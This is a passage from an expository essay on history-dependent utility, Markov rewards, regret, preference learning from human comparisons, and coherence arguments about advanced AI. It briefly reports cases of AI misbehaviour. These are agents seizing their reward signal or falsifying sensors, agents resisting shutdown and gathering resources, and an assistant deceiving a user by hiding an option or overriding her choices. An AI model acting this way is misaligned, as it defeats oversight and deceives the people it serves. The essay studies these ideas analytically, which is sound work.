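These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The hypothesis is therefore trivially true if rewards may depend on the entire past, but calculating them may require remembering all of it.

A Markov reward requires one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two distributions over what might happen, and let t·A mean that step t happens and then A follows. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that

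u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t in front of histories A and B may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step. If γ(t) = 1, for example, an agent facing a fair coin toss between the two histories doesn't care which one the extra step comes before. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and this condition if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

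If γ(t) may also be greater than 1, the four axioms make the new condition equivalent to a simpler one, namely that the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B. This resembles separability, because what has already happened can't change how the agent ranks what might follow.

Someone who feels worse about losing after refusing a certainty violates this condition. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 for nothing, $24,000 and $27,000, and a penalty r of 1, a 33/34 chance of $27,000 is worth about 1.019 to her, more than a certain $24,000. But after a step where she refused a guaranteed prize, the same chance is worth only about 0.990, so she prefers a certain $24,000. Her preferences over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward on these steps can represent them.

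Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher average, but a designer may prefer the first. In expected utility theory, the designer could express this preference by applying a function f to the total reward G, where f rises less and less steeply so that each additional unit of reward adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can have f(G) as its return when f is increasing and isn't a straight line. The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and that every sequence of states and actions counts, including those impossible in a particular environment.

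A risk-averse agent's willingness to gamble can depend on how much it has already earned, which the state may not show. Skalse and Abate point out that tree-shaped environments are an exception, because only one path leads to each state, so the state shows what happened before.

### Adding the past to the state

Designers can give other environments this property by adding a record of the past to the state. This is called state augmentation, and the record can often be small. The agent with two buttons needs to remember only which one it pressed in the red room. A risk-averse agent needs a running total of its rewards, so that it can receive f(total) at the end.

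The player's penalty needs one extra bit, which is 1 if she refused a sure gain and 0 otherwise. The designer then gives a single reward at the end of the game:

| Result | Bit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $27,000 | 0 or 1 | 1.05 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | −r |

With r = 1 and no discounting, 1A is worth 1 and 1B about 0.990, while 2A is worth 0.34 and 2B 0.3465. The agent therefore makes the usual Allais choices, 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, even though its reward depends only on the current state. So how much the designer includes in the state determines whether the penalty depends on the history or only on the state.

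One bit isn't enough for full regret. The strength of regret depends on the forgone payoff, so the state must record that payoff too. This is easy when the agent refuses a guaranteed $24,000, but if it chooses 2B and nobody shows it the draw for 2A, it never learns what 2A would have paid. The designer could use an estimate, as Krähmer and Stone did, but then the state must include the agent's beliefs about the option it rejected.

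Alternatively, the designer could watch the hidden draw and lower the reward when 2A would have won. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting rewards depend on what only the designer observes. But an agent that knew the rule could work out from a low reward that 2A would have won, so the draw would no longer be hidden from it.

The bit also depends on the designer knowing that the refused option was certain. Skalse and Abate study modal tasks, in which the reward depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. They prove that in any one known environment an ordinary reward can rank all policies as the modal task does, but that no single ordinary reward can do this in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

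Similarly, a designer who knew the odds could do without the bit and impose a penalty of r/34 for refusing 1A, whether or not the agent went on to lose. The agent would make the same choices in this game, but the penalty would be wrong if the chance of losing changed from 1/34 to 1/10. Skalse and Abate object that working out the right reward for each environment by hand defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue goals in environments that nobody has described in advance.

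State augmentation can't represent every goal, no matter how much of the history the state records. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Suppose each first reward is equally likely, and the agent's score is its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always produces a total of 1 and scores 1. The agent can follow the second policy only if it remembers the first reward.

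State augmentation makes the best policy possible but doesn't reproduce the full ranking, although Bowling and colleagues conclude that it solves the problem. An even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than a certain 0, even though a total of 2 is better than a total of 0. This ranking violates independence, so no utility function over histories of rewards can produce it.

### What the record costs

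Adding one bit to the state can double the number of states. Recording the full history requires far more, since an agent with two states and two actions has more than a million possible histories after ten steps. It also slows learning, because an agent that treats each history as a separate state never visits the same one twice in a single run. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards that depend on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

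Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduce the number of cases to consider. A reward machine has a small number of internal states and moves between them when events chosen by the designer occur. The reward depends on the machine's state and the current step. For the agent that should always move in the same direction, six machine states are enough: one for before the first move, one for each direction, and one for having turned. On a grid of 100 cells, there are 600 combinations of cell and machine state, whereas there are over a million possible sequences of ten moves.

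A reward machine can also speed up learning. The designer has written out its rules, so the agent can use a single move to learn what that move would have been worth in each of the six machine states. But the machine has finite memory, so it can record whether the agent has turned but can't keep an exact count that may grow without limit.

Limiting the record also partly answers the complaint that utility over histories can fit any behaviour. The function that gave utility 1 to following an arbitrary rule π depended on everything that had happened before, and an agent with one extra bit of memory can't follow most such rules. But Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the state. The limit therefore rules out only behaviour that needs more memory than the agent has.

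### Combining goals that discount the future differently

Rewards may have to depend on the past even when each of an agent's goals has a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 a day for play and 0.9 for work, so the agent cares much less about playing tomorrow than about playing today. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

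| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It puts off work every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each goal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. The combined preferences should satisfy them too, rank two options equally whenever every goal does, and depend to some extent on each goal. If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no Markov method of combining goals meets these conditions for every possible set of goals.

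The proof uses a theorem by Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. If two options differ only in how much play they offer, the combined preferences must discount the difference at the rate for play. If they differ only in work, the rate must be the one for work. The two rates are 0.5 and 0.9, so no single discount factor can meet both requirements. If all the goals have the same discount factor, the impossibility disappears and a fixed weighted sum of their rewards is enough.

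For other cases, Pitis lets the weights depend on the past. After each day, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, after the first day play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from the second day onwards is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each goal.

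This also gives the first day's preferences permanent control. Someone may want that from a plan to stop procrastinating, but it is less attractive if the agent will serve later generations with different preferences. Pitis therefore suggests gradually reducing the influence of past preferences, which gives up some dynamic consistency.

Pitis also objects to starting, as Bowling and colleagues do, from preferences over histories. People often judge a history partly by what could have happened instead, so their preferences over histories alone may not satisfy independence. Pitis starts from preferences over possible futures, each consisting of a current state and a policy to follow from there. This avoids judging a completed history without its alternatives, but it doesn't supply the forgone payoff that a regretful agent would need.

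### How much of the past does an agent need?

Pitis found a short record of the past that is enough for one type of goal. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, July 2026) addresses the general question of how much of the past the state must include. In its model, a decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods, while a physical state changes by chance. A history lists the states and amounts consumed so far. The decision maker can compare any pair of a history and a future plan with any other such pair, so the same plan may be better after an elating past than after a traumatic one.

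Haskell assumes that the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent, and that they agree with values fixed in advance for the final histories. More consumption now must be better if it leaves the value of the future unchanged. The amount consumed now must also not affect how the decision maker ranks uncertain futures of given value. With a further technical assumption about certain equivalents of uncertain futures, the utility of a plan after history h has the form

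U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, ũ))

Here c is current consumption, and ũ lists the utility of the future for each possible next state. M reduces this list to a single equivalent number, and W combines that number with c. M doesn't have to be an average, so the theory doesn't assume independence.

Haskell then defines when two histories can share a single state. They must end in the same physical state, and the agent must value every future plan equally after either one. They must also remain equivalent when followed by the same consumption and next state. His main theorem shows that, under the assumptions above, the agent can replace each history with its group of equivalent histories and still calculate utilities one period at a time. No record that distinguishes fewer histories allows this calculation.

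The agent can use this record to find a policy as good as any based on the full history. This requires that the available choices depend only on the record and that some continuity conditions hold. If two equivalent histories left the agent with different choices, the state would have to record that difference too.

How much this saves depends on the preferences. In one of Haskell's examples, a decision maker is more cautious when less confident. Confidence moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each good period and towards 0 after each bad one, so one number summarises the whole sequence. By the same test, one bit is enough for a fixed penalty r but not for full regret, because refusing $24,000 and refusing $27,000 have the same consequences under the fixed penalty, but not if the larger missed prize causes more regret. In the worst case, no two histories are equivalent, and the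 agent has to remember the whole history.

### Utility over actions and observations

An agent in the real world knows only what it has done and observed, not the full state of its environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a theory of such agents from about 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward, which it receives as part of its observations.

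Work in this tradition usually takes the reward as given. Bowling and colleagues contrast their question of which goals a reward can express with Peter Sunehag and Hutter's question of which agents are rational once the environment and reward are fixed. Sunehag and Hutter found that an agent that simply maximises expected utility can do worse than one that is optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

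Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that an agent which maximises a reward signal has a reason to take control of the signal. He proposed defining utility directly over the agent's whole sequence of actions and observations. Such an agent could still gain by altering its sensors to produce false observations with higher utility. Bill Hibbard therefore proposed in 2012 that the agent infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from what the model implies about the world.

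The two proposals lead to different behaviour in an agent that regrets missed payoffs. Suppose a single draw settles 2A and 2B. If the penalty applies only when the agent observes that 2A would have won, the agent will pay to have the draw hidden, as the regretful player would. If the penalty applies whenever 2A would have won, its probability under the agent's model when it chooses 2B is 0.01 whether or not the draw is hidden, so the agent has no reason to pay to hide it.

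### The button that someone must press

The AI researcher Abram Demski objects to the view that an agent's utility must be a computable function of the complete physical history of the universe. An agent may not know the right physics, and its goals are usually about people or objects, not particles. A designer can address this part of the objection by defining utility over a higher-level description and letting the agent learn how physics relates to it. Demski also argues that requiring the function to be computable excludes some reasonable goals.

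Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't mind when. A history has utility 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. A utility function over endless histories is computable only if a finite part of each history is enough to estimate its utility as closely as we like. This one isn't computable. A computer can confirm that the utility is 1 as soon as someone presses the button, but if nobody has pressed it after a million days, somebody still might, so the computer can never confirm that the utility is 0.

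Demski prefers a version of Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent needs values only for propositions such as "someone will press the button", not for every complete history. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that nobody will ever press the button, and that if somebody does, the first press comes on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If nobody has pressed it after three days, the chance that somebody eventually will is (1/16)/(1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9. The agent can calculate this even though it can't compute the utility of an endless history in which the button stays unpressed.

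This doesn't always work. Suppose a computer runs a randomly chosen program, and a device presses the button if and only if the program stops. One can calculate the probability that the button is pressed by any given day, but no algorithm can calculate, to arbitrary accuracy, the probability that it is ever pressed. Functions that fail the finite test can also leave an agent with no best choice. If pressing on day n is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1) and never pressing is worth 0, it is always better to wait one more day, but waiting forever is the worst option. Demski accepts that there may be no best policy and suggests trying to limit how much the agent loses through its mistakes. He allows such utility functions because people may have preferences of this kind, and he thinks a theory shouldn't rule them out from the start.

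Bowling and colleagues' method for comparing policies offers another way to express the goal. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, it always does at least as well on the finite history so far. If one bit records whether anyone has pressed the button, the designer can give an undiscounted reward of 1 for the first press. A policy of pressing on day five then beats never pressing, and nobody has to calculate the utility of an endless history. But pressing on day six is just as good as pressing on day five, so an agent that reconsiders each morning can keep putting it off and never press. Discounting would make an earlier press better, but the agent would then care when someone presses the button, which was not part of the original goal.

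## Should an agent that learns from people count their regret as a value?

A designer who writes a regret penalty into an agent's reward has already decided that regret matters, but an assistant that serves a particular person has to infer what she values from what she says and does. Suppose a woman always takes the certain $24,000 of 1A over the 33/34 chance of $27,000 in 1B because she fears regret. One day nobody can reach her, and her AI assistant must choose between the two for her.

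Suppose, as before, that $0, $24,000 and $27,000 are worth 0, 1 and 1.05 to her, and that the regret of losing subtracts 1. If avoiding regret is one of the things she values, 1B is worth about 0.990 and the assistant should take 1A. If her fear is a bias that keeps her from what she values, 1B is worth about 1.019 and the assistant should take it. Yudkowsky, who thinks such feelings compete with winning, would presumably recommend 1B. The assistant can't tell from her past choices which is true, because she takes 1A in either case.

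### What behaviour leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Each row below gives one explanation of why the woman takes 1A, and the last column shows what an assistant would choose if it accepted that explanation and served the values in it.

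| How she plans | What she values | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does what is best by her values | Money and avoiding regret | 1A |
| Acts as if regret mattered to her | Money only | 1B |
| Does what is worst by her values | The exact opposite of money and avoiding regret | 1B |
| Takes 1A whatever she values | Nothing | Either |
| Does what is best by her values | Doing whatever she in fact does | 1A |

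The last row uses the same trick as the utility function that gave 1 to every history in which an agent follows π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Gambles with shared and separate draws might reveal her motive, but not whether that motive is a value or a mistake.

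Choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour does little to identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given the program for the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, a short extra instruction runs the planner on the reward function, which gives the behaviour itself. Another short instruction combines this behaviour with a reward function that is always zero, as in the fourth row. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward function also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity barely distinguishes her values from their opposite.

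Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also contain many debatable judgements about what is rational. One of their examples is the disagreement among Slovic and Tversky's subjects over the Allais choices.

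The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the code for the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems like a mild requirement.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help where behaviour can't. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Alice calls in either case, but someone who could observe her reasoning would know which procedure she used. With a human brain, however, the observer would first have to find out which processes represent cards, Bob or winning.

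### Expressed regret as evidence

To choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, the assistant needs an assumption that it can't get from observation, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption. In the essay *Normative assumptions*, he considers one such assumption, that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what a person values.

In his example, chance gives someone either a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Let w be how much more she values the sword, so that w is negative if she prefers the iPhone. Without a normative assumption, her remarks are just more behaviour. We can infer limits on how much she values saying one thing or the other, but not the sign of w, because she never chose between the gifts. If we assume that expressed regret is informative, w can't be negative.

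This still doesn't prove that she plans well. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail completely at lying. Armstrong therefore lets her take actions that raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she repeatedly tries to get it and then says she wanted it, the simplest remaining explanation is that she is rational. So simplicity is useful once the observer starts from some normative assumption.

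Regret is hard to interpret because people express it for many reasons. Someone who has just opened a present from a beloved but formal relative may not say what she thinks of it. A rule that takes every remark at face value will be wrong about her, while a rule with an exception for every such context is too complicated to be preferred for its simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He also warns that an assistant guided by this assumption alone might simply minimise regret. One commenter imagines a person who regrets every choice she makes, so her regret gives no information about her preferences.

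Even genuine regret may be poor evidence that a person values avoiding regret. If the woman once took 1B, lost and regretted it, the assistant can conclude that she values $24,000 more than nothing, which it already knew, but not that she would, on reflection, give up money to avoid the feeling. Her attitude to her fear of regret would be better evidence. After years of taking 1A, she might wish that she had worried less about regret, or she might be glad that she had avoided it.

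### Is expected regret a good guide?

In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, the philosopher Schroeder (2018) accepts that anyone who cares about the pain of regret should take it into account. But he doubts that people care about this pain enough for regret theory to explain choices like the woman's. In his example, Aditya can have $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $10 million. If the extra $9 million is worth as much to him as the first million, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times the sure prize. The gamble carries a 10% chance of regret, so regret can justify taking the sure prize only if it is more than eight times as bad as $1 million is good. Schroeder finds it natural to see such concern for one's own feelings as pathological, unless something explains it.

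He thinks there is an explanation for major life decisions. Crystal, a doctor, is ranking hospitals for a fellowship. A famous hospital is only her third choice, but she expects to regret passing it up if she goes elsewhere and is unhappy. The matching system places each candidate at the highest hospital on her list that will take her. Crystal therefore ranks the famous hospital first and hopes that it rejects her, because she would then go to a hospital she likes better, knowing that the famous one was never available. She risks being placed at her third choice to find out whether it would take her, whereas the regretful gambler would pay to avoid learning what she missed.

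Schroeder argues that people see their lives as stories they write, and that some choices will remain important in any story they later tell about themselves. Regretting such a choice makes it hard to accept the story as one's own. Imagining this regret helps people find out which life they could accept having chosen, but it doesn't help in this way with minor choices, such as which soap to buy. On this account, the assistant should give the woman's fear more weight if the $24,000 would decide whether she can start a business than if it would make little difference to her life.

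Expected regret can mislead even in major decisions. Parents seldom regret having a child, while people without children sometimes regret not having one, so someone who only wanted to avoid regret would apparently have as many children as possible. Schroeder replies that parents who love their child will tell a story that makes sense of the decision, but that doesn't mean a person still deciding wants that story now.

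People can also judge a good decision to be a mistake in hindsight. In a case that Schroeder takes from the philosopher Donald Regan, a flood threatens ten miners who are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. The rescuer should block neither, although she knows she will later think she should have blocked the shaft the miners were in. An assistant that simply predicted her later judgement would learn that blocking neither was a mistake.

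McQueen (2017) argues in *When Should we Regret?* that a person should reject regret over a decision if the reasons available to her and her values at the time justified it. For example, if Sam, who loves new food, tries an unfamiliar dish and gets sick, she should resist her regret. David knows that he behaves badly when drunk, but orders a strong cocktail on a first date to impress someone. He should accept his regret, because he already had the information that counted against the drink.

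If the woman values only money, 1B is a justified choice and she should reject any regret after losing. McQueen concludes that people should generally worry less about future regret, but acknowledges that rejecting a feeling doesn't always make it go away, so the assistant might still spare her some pain by taking 1A. And if caution is one of her deepest values, 1B may not have been justified for her. She can use McQueen's test to decide how to treat her regret once she knows what she values, but that is what the assistant is trying to find out.

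### When the assistant makes the choice

Both philosophers connect regret with a person's own decisions, though neither discusses assistants. McQueen distinguishes agent regret, the painful wish that one had acted differently, from regret about events such as a tornado or an election result. If the assistant takes 1B and loses, the woman may be disappointed or angry with it, but she didn't refuse the $24,000 herself. It is also less clear, in Schroeder's terms, that she wrote the refusal into her own life.

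She may still regret relying on the assistant, so some of the penalty could remain. With her utilities, 1B is better whenever the penalty is below 0.65. If her own choice would carry a penalty of 1, the assistant should take 1B when delegation removes more than 35% of it. So even an assistant that counts her regret as a value may have to choose differently from her. This doesn't follow if she dislikes the fact that someone refused a sure prize on her behalf, because delegation doesn't change that fact.

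Delegation also makes it possible for the assistant to deceive the woman. If only the feeling of regret matters, the assistant could take 1B and never mention that 1A was available. She might object to this more than to losing the money. If so, honesty is another value the assistant has to learn.

Treating her fear as a bias is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent which serves a person's inferred values can gain by overriding her behaviour whenever it falls short of those values. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet represent self-determination. If an agent took over a decision as important as Crystal's, it might spare the person regret, but it might also keep her from making the choice herself, which is why the regret mattered.

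### Learning from comparisons of behaviour

Designers often train agents by showing people two short stretches of behaviour and asking which they prefer, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how people make these comparisons, and that assumption affects what the agent learns.

The older model assumes that people compare the total reward within each stretch. If σ₁ and σ₂ are two stretches of equal length and r is the hidden Markov reward, the probability that someone prefers σ₁ is

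P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr in σ₁ − Σr in σ₂), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each stretch fell short of the best available behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the expected total reward from state s if the agent acts as well as possible, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Then

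regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so the older model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the goal about 98% of the time.

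"Regret" here means a shortfall in expected reward, which nobody has to feel. It also ignores luck. If the reward is the utility of the money alone, the woman's gambles look like this:

| Behaviour and result | Total reward | Regret in Knox's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 1A and gets $24,000 | 1 | 0.019 |
| Takes 1B and wins | 1.05 | 0 |
| Takes 1B and loses | 0 | 0 |

Someone who chose 1B and lost would feel the most regret, but her regret in this sense is zero because 1B was the better decision. The model also predicts a very slight preference for losing with 1B over winning with 1A.

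Ignoring luck has an advantage for learning. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but evaluators who always prefer the larger total will rank winning first, safety second and losing last whether the prize is 9 or 11. Evaluators who compare shortfalls will favour the safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky one when it is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of shortfalls are always enough to identify the best policies, while comparisons of total reward sometimes aren't.

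Knox and colleagues then tested both models on people recruited online. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, earning 50 for reaching the destination, losing 50 for hitting a sheep, and losing a little for each move. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Removing participants who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The total-reward model had an average prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These errors correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 54% and 57%, respectively. Agents trained with the regret model also needed fewer comparisons to reach near-optimal performance, although both models did well with enough data.

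The improvement may have little to do with thinking about rejected options. The van moved deterministically, and in deterministic tasks the regret formula reduces to V\* at the start, minus the rewards along the way, minus V\* at the end. The result shows that people consider where a route leads as well as the rewards along it, but it doesn't show whether they would forgive a good decision that turned out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how researchers ask.

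Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's comparisons are easy to influence. Showing participants each route's total reward or regret, or training them to calculate it, moved their answers towards the corresponding model. Training in total reward still had an effect when participants moved to a different task, but training in regret did not, perhaps because it was more tiring. Changing the wording of the question helped only in some settings. These methods aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. An assistant that asks the woman about a lost 1B could likewise get one answer if it asks about the decision and another if it asks about the result.

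### Training directly on shortfalls

The regret model is hard to use because V\* and Q\* change whenever the algorithm revises its guess about the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by learning a policy without first learning a reward. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gains from keeping its actions varied. There the best policy π\* satisfies

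Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = α · log π\*(a | s)

where α is a positive constant and π\*(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The left side is the regret of one action with its sign reversed, so the algorithm can replace regret with the policy's own probabilities. Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy would take each of two actions in one stretch with probability 0.9, and each of two actions in another with probability 0.3, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 90%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit people's answers as well as possible.

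On simulated robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues' method matched earlier methods that use reinforcement learning, while training 1.6 times faster and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per stretch of behaviour, it did better on five of six tasks. Hejna and colleagues also prove that the method finds the best policy if people's preferences follow the regret model and the data are unlimited.

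Under that condition, if the woman consistently prefers behaviour that takes 1A, the algorithm infers that 1A is the better action by her standards and learns to take it. Her fear of regret then counts as a value, because the model assumes that she can recognise a good decision, apart from random errors.

Using the wrong model of comparisons may do less harm than one would expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare shortfalls but the algorithm assumes they compare total reward, so it learns the negative of regret and treats it as a reward. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), maximising this mistaken reward still leads to an equivalent best policy. That paper uses contrastive preference learning, as does *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025),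 which trains agents to act safely from recorded data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the choice of comparison model has mattered little for most language models because training usually treats a whole response as a single action.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to individual steps of reasoning. They argue that someone judging a half-finished solution imagines how it will continue, so a promising start can look good or bad depending on who is expected to finish it. They therefore define regret as the best achievable value minus the value expected if the system that wrote the step also writes the rest. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences. These gains support the training method, but they are weaker evidence that people judge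 solutions this way, since a measure of shortfall can be useful without matching how people think.

*SP3O* (2026) criticises the regret model for assuming that people know too much about how actions affect the world. It proposes a model between total reward and regret, in which evaluators need to understand only the consequences of the policy they are judging. The woman's knowledge matters too. If she believed that 1B wins only nine times in ten, she would prefer 1A even without any fear of regret, and an algorithm that assumed she knew the odds would mistake her error for something she values.

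## What do preferences over histories mean for predictions about advanced AI?

We can't yet observe the choices of AI systems far more capable than today's, so some researchers have tried to predict their behaviour from capability alone. They argue that a very capable agent won't let others exploit it, so it will behave as though it were maximising a utility function. They conclude from this that it will pursue results in the world, even if people try to stop it. The last step is much harder to defend if utility can depend on the history.

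### From coherence to goals

The argument has three premises:

1. A very capable agent will not make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, or at least none that people could spot.
2. An agent that makes no such choices behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. An agent that behaves in this way is goal-directed.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured results more likely. Such an agent has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both usually help, whatever results it favours.

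Yudkowsky defends the link between avoiding losses and having a utility function in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with a money pump, in which someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with her original slice.

The same reasoning works without stated circular preferences. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate fits her trades, because she paid four apples for each orange and later sold one orange for two apples and another for three.

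In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If his decisions don't fit a consistent price per life, he could save more people by moving the money around. This is true even if he has no price in mind or finds the idea of one offensive. But the rule holds only for options that are small enough, since some projects are too large for his budget.

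Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But we probably won't be able to see where a machine much more intelligent than us falls short of coherence, so he thinks it may make sense to treat it as having coherent preferences. He also allows for exceptions, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a huge scale and whose designers prevent it from improving itself.

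Not everyone accepts that mathematicians have proved the link. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, suggests that one might prove that any agent without a consistent preference ordering follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. *There are no coherence theorems* collects and disputes several stronger statements of this kind. A resolute agent, for example, can violate independence and still avoid a certain loss by keeping to its plan.

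Even if the link holds, each example depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. Robert wants to save lives, Alice wants more fruit, and the pizza buyer cares about the slice and the penny. Yudkowsky states most of these assumptions and says that the theorem doesn't determine what anyone should value. The argument about AI similarly depends on the assumption that the system cares about results.

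### Shah's objection

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this assumption doesn't follow from the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function depends on defining utility over histories.

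One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches at random. We can describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes, but it has no use for money or computers and no reason to prevent people from switching it off. If it breaks down, the breakdown can be part of the history with utility 1. Nobody can exploit the robot either, because it has no preferences that a trader could use against it.

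Shah argues that even a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it could contain a part that predicts the world very accurately without affecting the robot's movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but the argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what people would build.

He also considers a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, so they would constrain almost nothing there, and the main remaining requirement would be transitivity. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too, but it would be very surprising if the danger followed from transitivity alone.

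According to Shah, the theorem shows how to describe preferences compactly. Recording an agent's choice between every pair of 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 entries. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes is enough. If they satisfy all the axioms, 1,000 numbers also determine its choices among all lotteries over those outcomes. The axioms allow any numbers, so we can't infer from the axioms alone whether the agent wants power, pizza or a particular sequence of twitches.

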